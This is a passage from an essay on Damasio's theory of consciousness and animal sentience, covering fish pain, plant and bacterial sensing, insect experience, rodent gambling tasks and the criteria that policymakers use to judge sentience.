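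Key reasonably asks for a mechanism, but he has not supplied one, since amplifying and spreading a signal does not explain why an injury hurts. His principle that structure determines function also helps his opponents. If nuclei in the human brainstem produce pain, similar nuclei in a fish should produce it too. The two sides disagree mainly about which human structures produce pain, and experiments on fish alone cannot settle that.

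Scientists read the evidence from mammals in opposite ways. Panksepp (2016) thought it quite substantial evidence that structures below the cortex are enough for emotional feeling, "at least in mammals". *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* starts from the assumption that a mammal or bird needs its cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex, to feel anything. Animals without one can still approach and withdraw from things, react with apparent emotion and learn simple associations. Panksepp's side can take this behaviour as a sign of feeling, while the review takes it as proof that the behaviour does not require feeling.

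The analogy between species in step 5 has a further weakness. The neuroscientist Georg Striedter, one of the commentators, pointed out that a fish can swim without its forebrain, whereas damage to the motor cortex paralyses a primate. He meant that lower brain regions may do more in fish than in people, which would favour the view that fish feel pain. But it also suggests that matching regions can have different roles in different species. If control of movement shifted to higher regions as primates evolved, feeling may have shifted too, and human patients would then be weak evidence both for and against feeling in fish.

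### How Damasio's claims changed

Damasio has grown a good deal more confident about fish since 2016, but he was confident before that. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he held that core consciousness is not exclusively human. He went further in his 2011 TED talk, *The Quest to Understand Consciousness*, saying that the design of the brainstem is very similar across vertebrates and that this was one of his reasons for thinking other species have conscious minds.

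| Date | What Damasio said about other animals |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Core consciousness is not exclusively human, and some other animals have simple levels of extended consciousness |
| 2011 | Other vertebrates have conscious minds, though less rich than human ones |
| 2016 | Fish may not feel pain, but their lack of a human-like cortex does not show this |
| Early 2020s | It is wise to be cautious about when sentience emerged in evolution |
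| 2024 | Homeostatic feelings are essential to consciousness in vertebrates |
| 2026 | All mammals, all birds and fish are conscious, and so are probably most reptiles |

Andrew Rowan and colleagues drew on neurobiology and clinical neurology to argue that sentience is widespread among animals. In *The reality and prevalence of animal sentience*, a commentary on their article, Damasio called them "wisely cautious" about when sentience evolved.

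The statements of 2016 and 2026 do not strictly contradict each other, because a fish could be conscious without feeling pain. Some people cannot feel pain but still see, hear and enjoy things. However, Damasio always lists pain among the homeostatic feelings on which he thinks consciousness rests, so it would be strange for fish to have the others and lack this one. He included fish in 2026 because, he said, their complicated nervous systems inform them about the state of their lives, as human nervous systems do. He was stating step 5 as a fact, and he did not support it with any new finding about fish. He was also surer of fish than of reptiles, which is odd because reptiles are more closely related to mammals and birds than fish are, and have a simple three-layered cortex.

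However, Damasio's theory had changed in a way that strengthened the case for feeling in fish. Feelings no longer needed the second map, which he had placed partly in the cingulate cortex, so an animal could have them without any cortex. It would still need the right kind of nerves. The figures for bare fibres in the vagus nerve come from cats and people, so the case for fish would also need evidence that their internal nerves work in the same way.

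A theory based on feeling can still exclude fish. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey shares Damasio's and Seth's emphasis on feelings, but concludes that only mammals and birds have inner awareness. *Only mammals and birds are sentient* summarises his 2023 book.

### Bacteria, plants and the lower boundary

Damasio holds that nothing without a nervous system can feel. Damasio and Damasio distinguish feeling from *sensing*, which every living cell does. When a chemical touches a bacterium's outer membrane, the cell detects it and responds, for example by swimming towards food. A plant short of water produces a hormone that closes the pores in its leaves. These responses help the organism, but the Damasios argue that it does not know it has sensed or done anything. Without nerve cells it cannot make maps or images of its own interior, so it cannot represent the problem it is solving. They suggest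 that the intelligence in these responses belongs to the species more than to the individual.

The thirsty walker best supports this distinction. Her kidneys held back water before she felt anything, much as the plant's pores closed. If a human body can save water without feeling, a plant's doing so is no evidence that it feels. The same example shows that a nervous system is not enough for feeling, because her brain controlled her kidneys. Yet when Nautilus asked Damasio about the simplest conscious life form, he declined to name an animal and said only that it would have a nervous system inside a body. Taken literally, that would include worms and insects.

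Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022), in *All living organisms are sentient*, reject the boundary. They argue that bacteria learn, form stable memories and communicate, and that all organisms have feelings in the form of "states of preference". They answer the objection that feelings are private by arguing that people recognise suffering in a fish flopping about in a boat, although they have no idea what its distress is like. This answer works better for fish than for bacteria, because a fish struggles much as an injured mammal does and a bacterium gives no comparable sign.

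The Damasios reply that nothing in a single cell could produce the images that feeling requires. Reber and his colleagues do not accept that requirement, so the two sides disagree partly about what "feeling" means. If a state of preference is enough for feeling, it is hard to explain why a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does not feel something too. The Damasios' requirement clearly excludes bacteria, but they have not shown that experience needs such images.

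In *Plant sentience?* (2023), Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue only that scientists should investigate the possibility of feeling in plants as rigorously as in animals. In their view, people dismiss the idea because they wrongly regard plant behaviour as inflexible and underestimate the electrical signals that plants use. Damasio and Damasio replied in *Sensing is a far cry from sentience* (2023) that the hypothesis of plant sentience confuses sensing with sentience, because a plant can detect something and respond appropriately without experiencing anything.

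The Damasios are right that an appropriate response does not prove feeling, but Segundo-Ortin and Calvo can accept this and still ask how anyone knows that plants *only* sense. The better reason to doubt that plants feel is the lack of positive evidence. Experiments that reported associative learning in plants have either lacked essential controls or failed to replicate. Even a good demonstration of such learning would leave the question open, because people can learn without awareness.

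### A remembered self

In the 2011 talk, Damasio said that very many species share the core self. He thought that whales and dolphins, primates, and "everybody's dogs at home" also have an autobiographical self to some degree, but gave no evidence for the list.

Some of the best evidence that animals remember past events comes from birds. The psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms, which the jays prefer. Jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the worms after a few hours, but for the peanuts after several days. They must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. This is part of what a remembered self needs, but it does not show that a jay relives hiding a worm or regards that moment as part of its own life.

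The philosopher David DeGrazia discusses *narrative identity*, a sense of one's life as a story. He considers the idea that only language users can have one, so he starts looking for it in apes that have learned some language. Damasio's autobiographical self requires less, since language enriches it but is not essential to it.

Recognising oneself in a mirror, another common test, is even less closely related to feeling. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* points out that an animal could pass by using sight and its sense of its own movements, so passing would not show whether it can feel pain. Failing would not show that it cannot, either.

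### Whether suffering needs a past

On Damasio's current account, an animal does not need a remembered self to suffer, because pain and thirst are conscious by themselves. The young mother with amnesia could presumably be in pain and not remember it the next day. Extended consciousness adds other ways to suffer, such as guilt over an argument or dread of next month's operation.

Memory can also make suffering easier to bear. A woman with a broken leg knows that the ambulance is coming and that the bone will heal. A fox in a trap probably can't expect relief, so its pain may be all it is aware of. Someone who accepts Damasio's theory therefore cannot assume that an animal with less memory suffers less.

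Derbyshire (2016) doesn't think a feeling confined to the present counts as pain in the full sense. In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, he allows that circuits below the cortex might give fish an immediate, raw experience, but he thinks full pain is a state of explicit knowing, which requires a cortex. Damasio was closer to this view in 1999 than he is now, because he then distinguished having a feeling from knowing that one has it. Derbyshire's distinction gives people little reason to ignore raw experience, though it may be useful in psychology. Surgeons anaesthetise newborn babies even though the babies probably have no explicit knowledge that they are in pain.

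These differences make it misleading to rank animals as more or less conscious. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) propose five separate dimensions: how much detail an animal perceives, how rich its good and bad feelings are, how unified its experience is at one time, how well it connects experiences across time, and how aware it is of itself. An animal could have intense feelings but barely connect today's experiences with last week's. Damasio later replaced the term "extended consciousness" with "extended mind", which fits this approach.

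### How people should treat animals

Damasio has drawn few practical conclusions. Neither the 2016 commentary nor the 2024 paper recommends anything about the treatment of animals. When Nautilus asked him how understanding consciousness might help humanity, he talked about recognising suffering in other people.

Others disagree about how much evidence a person needs before acting. Someone who would protect an animal only if it certainly feels will find step 4 useless, because it shows only that fish *may* feel. For someone who thinks a serious possibility is enough, step 4 already provides most of the case for protecting fish. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* takes the second position. It does not conclude that fish are sentient, but it treats them as though they were and studies how to improve the lives of laboratory zebrafish. Similarly, a contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's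 *Debating Fish Pain* doubts that fish feel pain but advocates for their welfare. Key, however, denies that fish should get the benefit of the doubt.

More than 500 academics and scientists signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024. According to doc.surf's *Animal consciousness*, they found strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates. Unlike Damasio, they drew a practical conclusion, asking for decisions that affect animals to take this into account. They were more cautious about fish, however, than he was two years later.

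Precaution becomes harder to apply as more organisms are thought to feel. Reber and his colleagues think that humans have special responsibilities because of their special abilities. But if every cell has feelings, eating a salad or taking antibiotics harms something that can feel, and a rule against causing such harm would be impossible to follow. Damasio's account avoids this difficulty because it holds that plants sense but do not feel, so a person who gives up fish to spare them pain can eat beans without causing pain.

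## Invertebrates and decision tests on animals

Damasio's case for feeling in fish relies on the similarity between their brainstems and the human brainstem. A bumblebee has no such brainstem. A honeybee's brain, though very large for an insect's, has fewer than a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

A bee meets the condition that Damasio gave Nautilus in 2026, since it has a nervous system inside a body. Cooperman writes that Damasio considers even a bumblebee's tiny ganglia enough for consciousness, but she does not quote him on this. Damasio and Damasio (2024) were less definite. Their abstract attributes consciousness based on homeostatic feelings to organisms with nervous systems in general, but their conclusion mentions only vertebrates. The narrower claim is safer because the physiology behind it comes from animals such as rats, cats and people.

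### Bare nerves everywhere

In vertebrates, Damasio can contrast the thin, bare fibres that carry hunger with the well-insulated ones that carry touch. This contrast is missing in most invertebrates, because hardly any of their nerve fibres have myelin. When a squid flees, a giant nerve fibre up to a millimetre thick sends fast, all-or-nothing pulses to the muscles that squirt out water. Singer and Damasio associate this kind of work with insulated fibres, but the squid's fibre has no myelin. The fibres that serve a bee's eyes are bare too, so if bare fibres were a sign of feeling, a bee's vision would count as feeling as much as its hunger does.

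Contact with the blood might be a better marker. An insect's blood washes freely around its organs, but a layer of supporting cells forms a blood–brain barrier. Researchers could look for gaps in it, like those in the human subfornical organ, and check whether neurons that respond to hunger or thirst lie there. Damasio and Damasio do not discuss this. Finding such gaps would show that an insect's body and nervous system mix in the way the theory requires, but as with the human kidneys, this would not be evidence that the insect feels anything.

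The Damasios also emphasise that the nervous system lies entirely inside the body. This fact cannot distinguish feeling from other processing in any animal, because the nerves for sight are inside the body too.

### A bee's brain and a vertebrate's midbrain

Another argument for feeling in insects compares what brains do, so it does not require their nerves to be alike. In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016), the philosopher Klein and the biologist Barron use "subjective experience" to mean a simple awareness of the world, without any reflection on that awareness. Their argument has four steps.

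1. In people, the capacity for experience depends on the midbrain (the top part of the brainstem) and structures connected with it, and not on the cortex.
2. Those structures support experience by combining information about an animal's surroundings and its needs in a single model of the animal moving through space.
3. The insect brain produces a similar model.
4. So insects may have the capacity for experience too.

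The second step, from Merker, is that the model has to allow for the animal's own movement. When a bee turns left, everything it sees slides to the right, and its brain has to distinguish this from a flower blowing in the wind. In vertebrates, the superior colliculus helps do this by combining sight, hearing and touch with signals about the body's position and movement. Klein and Barron find insect counterparts to this and other parts of the system.

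| Job | In vertebrates | In insects |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the moving animal's position | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Learning what things are worth | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Registering hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of neurons |
| Selecting one action | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

Klein and Barron take part of their evidence for the first step from Damasio. They cite his work with Parvizi on the brainstem, and the studies of patients B and R, to argue that the capacity for consciousness does not reliably depend on any part of the cortex. But Damasio thinks that feeling the state of the body comes first and that images of the world join it, while Klein and Barron think consciousness requires both in one model.

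The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and seems to meet Damasio's condition, because some of its 302 neurons respond to its internal state. Klein and Barron exclude it because it has no senses that tell it where things are. A hungry nematode wanders at random, while a hungry ant or bee heads for a place where it has found food before.

They also exclude box jellyfish, which hunt using eyes with lenses. A jellyfish's sense organs steer nearby parts of its body independently, and no central system combines the information. Damasio could exclude these animals by insisting that feeling requires maps of the body, as he says it does, but then a nervous system inside a body would no longer be enough.

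### Objections to the human evidence

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, argues that the evidence for the first step is weak. He points out that the children Merker described had remnants of cortex, and that the scans Klein and Barron cite of people waking from anaesthesia showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as well as the midbrain. The experimenters took opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, although unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands.

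Blindsight raises another difficulty. People with damage to the main visual area of the cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet guess better than chance about what is there. Their intact midbrain does not seem to give them visual experience of that area.

In *Insect consciousness*, a reply to 19 commentaries, Klein and Barron (2016) argue that the cortex affects what people experience, while the midbrain gives them the capacity to experience anything. This fits blindsight, since patients with the condition remain conscious of other things. But these patients also keep most of their cortex, so they are not evidence that the midbrain is enough. People who lose the cingulate cortex on both sides may lie mute and still, but Klein and Barron argue that they remain conscious, whereas Damasio had concluded that his patient L did not.

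Birch thinks any attempt to apply a human theory to animals faces a dilemma. Global workspace theory has good evidence because healthy adults can report what they experience, but it does not specify how much of the human system a bee would need. A theory that requires only a midbrain is easy to apply to animals, but its evidence has to come from people who cannot report. Damasio has the same problem, since patient B could describe his hunger but the children with almost no cortex could not describe anything.

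Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) add in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on visual consciousness. They also object that Damasio and Carvalho (2013) relied heavily on Merker's descriptions of the children when they located feeling in the brainstem.

Key and his colleagues instead propose that feeling pain requires one circuit that predicts the output of a sensory pathway and another that predicts the first circuit's output, using information from the rest of the brain. They argue that fruit flies lack this arrangement and so cannot feel pain, though they accept that their model or current knowledge of the fly's wiring may be deficient. They base the requirement on their account of the human cortex, which may be only one way of producing feeling. Damasio denies that consciousness needs prediction.

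Klein and Barron restate their theory in terms of decisions in *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025). A foraging bee has to weigh nectar, pollen, energy and danger, and the value of each depends on her own hunger and her colony's needs. So her brain must put sights, bodily needs and memories into a common form before it can estimate what each action is worth. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a *phenomenal interface* and think it produces basic consciousness. But they begin by assuming that some such structures are sufficient for consciousness, so the new version does not answer Birch.

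Klein and Barron's account gives bodily needs a role that Damasio would recognise. Signs of food attract fruit flies only when the flies are hungry. A robot could follow the same rule, but Klein and Barron exclude room-cleaning robots because the robots solve the problem differently. The exact computation that matters is unknown, so it is hard to say which differences should count.

### Rats with sugar pellets

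If feelings help people choose well, as the somatic marker hypothesis proposes, perhaps an animal that chooses well has feelings. Researchers have adapted the Iowa Gambling Task for rats and mice, mainly to study the brain and psychiatric disorders.

van den Bos, Koot and de Visser (2014), in *A rodent version of the Iowa Gambling Task*, describe a box with four arms, two of them always empty. In the good arm, a rat finds one sugar pellet on eight visits out of ten and pellets soaked in bitter quinine on the other two. In the bad arm, it finds three sugar pellets on one visit out of ten and quinine-soaked pellets on the other nine. Ten visits therefore earn it eight good pellets in one arm and three in the other, although the bad arm offers the larger single reward. Rats and mice explore for the first 40 to 60 of 120 trials and then choose the good arm more often, much as people gradually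 move to the good decks.

The bitter pellets are not quite like losing money, because a rat that eats three good pellets never ends up with fewer than it started with. Other versions use time-outs, which take away some of the rat's chances to earn food. *Suppression of Pain in the Late Phase of Chronic Trigeminal Neuropathic Pain* describes one in which rats first learn to poke their noses into four holes for equal rewards. Once they can earn 100 pellets in half an hour, they take an hour-long test in which each hole gives a different amount of food and carries a different risk of a time-out.

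Rats, like people, differ in how they choose. In 2009 Marion Rivalan and her colleagues found that most of their rats worked out which options were better, while a minority kept choosing the worse ones. *Individual differences in training time in the rat gambling task* (2025) reports that the time rats take to learn the procedure does not predict how they later choose, so the poor choosers are probably not just slow learners.

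Studies that interfere with the rats' prefrontal cortex suggest that the region is involved in these choices. Van den Bos and colleagues found that inactivating part of it, the prelimbic cortex, affected rats that already preferred the good arm but not rats still exploring. Interfering with the infralimbic cortex, which they think may correspond to the human vmPFC, affected rats at both stages.

Experimenters decide which rats to treat, so these studies avoid the biased selection of patients in the Iowa experiments. The results are therefore useful evidence about the brain regions in Damasio's hypothesis, but they do not show whether rats use somatic markers.

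### Why a good choice does not show feeling

The equations that reproduce human play on the card game have no term for feelings, and they could describe a rat just as well. Very simple systems also learn to avoid harm, including nematodes and the severed spinal cords that Key mentioned in the dispute over fish pain. Birch thinks it would be credulous to infer feeling from this learning alone, though he does not rule it out.

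Poor choices do not show a *lack* of feeling either. Elliot could not manage his life, but nobody doubts that he could feel thirst and pain. In the facial-nerve study, suppressing the rats' long-standing pain did not restore good decision-making, so their choices did not reliably show how much pain they were in.

Klein and Barron describe a similar difficulty with honeybees. In a visual test, bees got a reward for a right choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one, but they could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the choice was hard, which improved their overall results. They may have known that they were unsure, but they may also have left by default whenever neither option attracted them more. Klein and Barron conclude that no behavioural test will be enough on its own, and that researchers also have to find out how the brain produces the behaviour.

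### A shocked crab and a hot feeder

Trade-offs between harm and reward are more informative than simple avoidance. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a less preferred kind of shell than a preferred one. A fixed reflex would have made them leave both kinds equally often.

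Matilda Gibbons and her colleagues found a similar trade-off in bumblebees in 2022. Some of the feeders were unpleasantly hot. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the others held equally sweet sugar water, but drank from the hot ones more when the others held less sweet water.

These animals must have combined information about harm and reward, but a program could do that with a simple rule, without feeling any heat. Suppose it scores each feeder by its percentage of sugar and subtracts 15 if the feeder is hot. A hot feeder with 40 per cent sugar then scores 25, so the program chooses it over a cool one with 20 per cent but not over a cool one with 30.

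*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that test for emotions more directly. In one, bumblebees learned that a blue target held sugar water and a green one did not. They hesitated when shown a turquoise target, but bees that had just received a surprise drop of sugar water approached it faster, as if they had become more optimistic. This effect depended on dopamine. Bumblebees also rolled small balls repeatedly without reward, and young bees did so more than older ones.

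The surprise drop may have made the bees feel better, or it may only have raised the value their brains assigned to an uncertain target. Chittka and colleagues cite recent work that favours an emotion-like bias over changes in attention or motivation. But an emotion-like bias, in Damasio's sense of "emotion", does not imply a feeling. They also warn that appearances can mislead. Animals that cannot escape repeated shocks may stop trying even when an exit opens. This looks like despair, but experimenters have produced the same behaviour in headless cockroaches. Even so, Chittka and colleagues think the evidence as a whole makes some form of experience in insects increasingly probable.

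### Judging the evidence without a complete theory

Birch recommends a middle course between applying a full theory of human consciousness to animals and using no theory at all. He assumes only that consciously perceiving something makes a group of mental abilities easier. Researchers would look for that group in bees and test whether the abilities disappear together under *masking*. In people, masking means showing one image so briefly before another that they do not notice the first. This is a better test than looking for any single clever choice by a bee, though it still assumes that consciousness helps bees in the ways it helps people.

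For practical decisions, Birch led a 2021 review for the British government that used eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system and its response to drugs:

- The animal has receptors that detect harm.
- It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
- Connections link the receptors to those regions.
- Painkillers or anaesthetics change its response to harm.

The others concern behaviour:

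- It trades off harm against reward.
- It protects an injury, for example by guarding or rubbing it.
- It learns about harm in ways that go beyond getting used to it or becoming more sensitive.
- It values a painkiller when it is injured.

The review found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. In Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment, which illustrates the last criterion, octopuses injected with acid in one arm came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses did not. A program could imitate this too, but all eight signs together are harder to explain without feeling than one alone. Parliament included octopuses and crabs in its 2022 law on animal sentience.

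The New York Declaration of 2024 also weighs many kinds of evidence. Among invertebrates, it finds a realistic possibility of consciousness in at least insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crabs and their relatives.

| Animal | Damasio's condition of 2026, taken literally | Klein and Barron | New York Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee | Conscious | Has the capacity for experience | Realistic possibility |
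| Crab | Conscious | Probably has it | Realistic possibility |
| Octopus | Conscious | A good candidate | Realistic possibility |
| Box jellyfish | Conscious | Lacks it | Not named |
| Nematode | Conscious | Lacks it | Not named |

Damasio and the Declaration therefore both allow that consciousness may extend well beyond vertebrates, but with different degrees of confidence and for different reasons. The Declaration's conclusion does not depend on Damasio's claims about the brainstem or bare nerve fibres, so it does not support his theory. Someone who believes that consciousness requires a global workspace could also accept it. The criteria about pain come closest to Damasio's concerns. Klein and Barron likewise group pain with hunger and thirst as sensations that protect the body, and find it odd to grant insects consciousness while denying them pain.

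On Damasio's account, a bean plant feels nothing, but the insects that a farmer kills to protect it might. Klein and Barron suggest that people may owe duties mainly to groups of invertebrates, such as a duty not to drive honeybees extinct with pesticides. Such a duty would be easier to follow than a duty to every bee. But if bees matter because they can feel pain, it is hard to see why a single bee's pain should not count.
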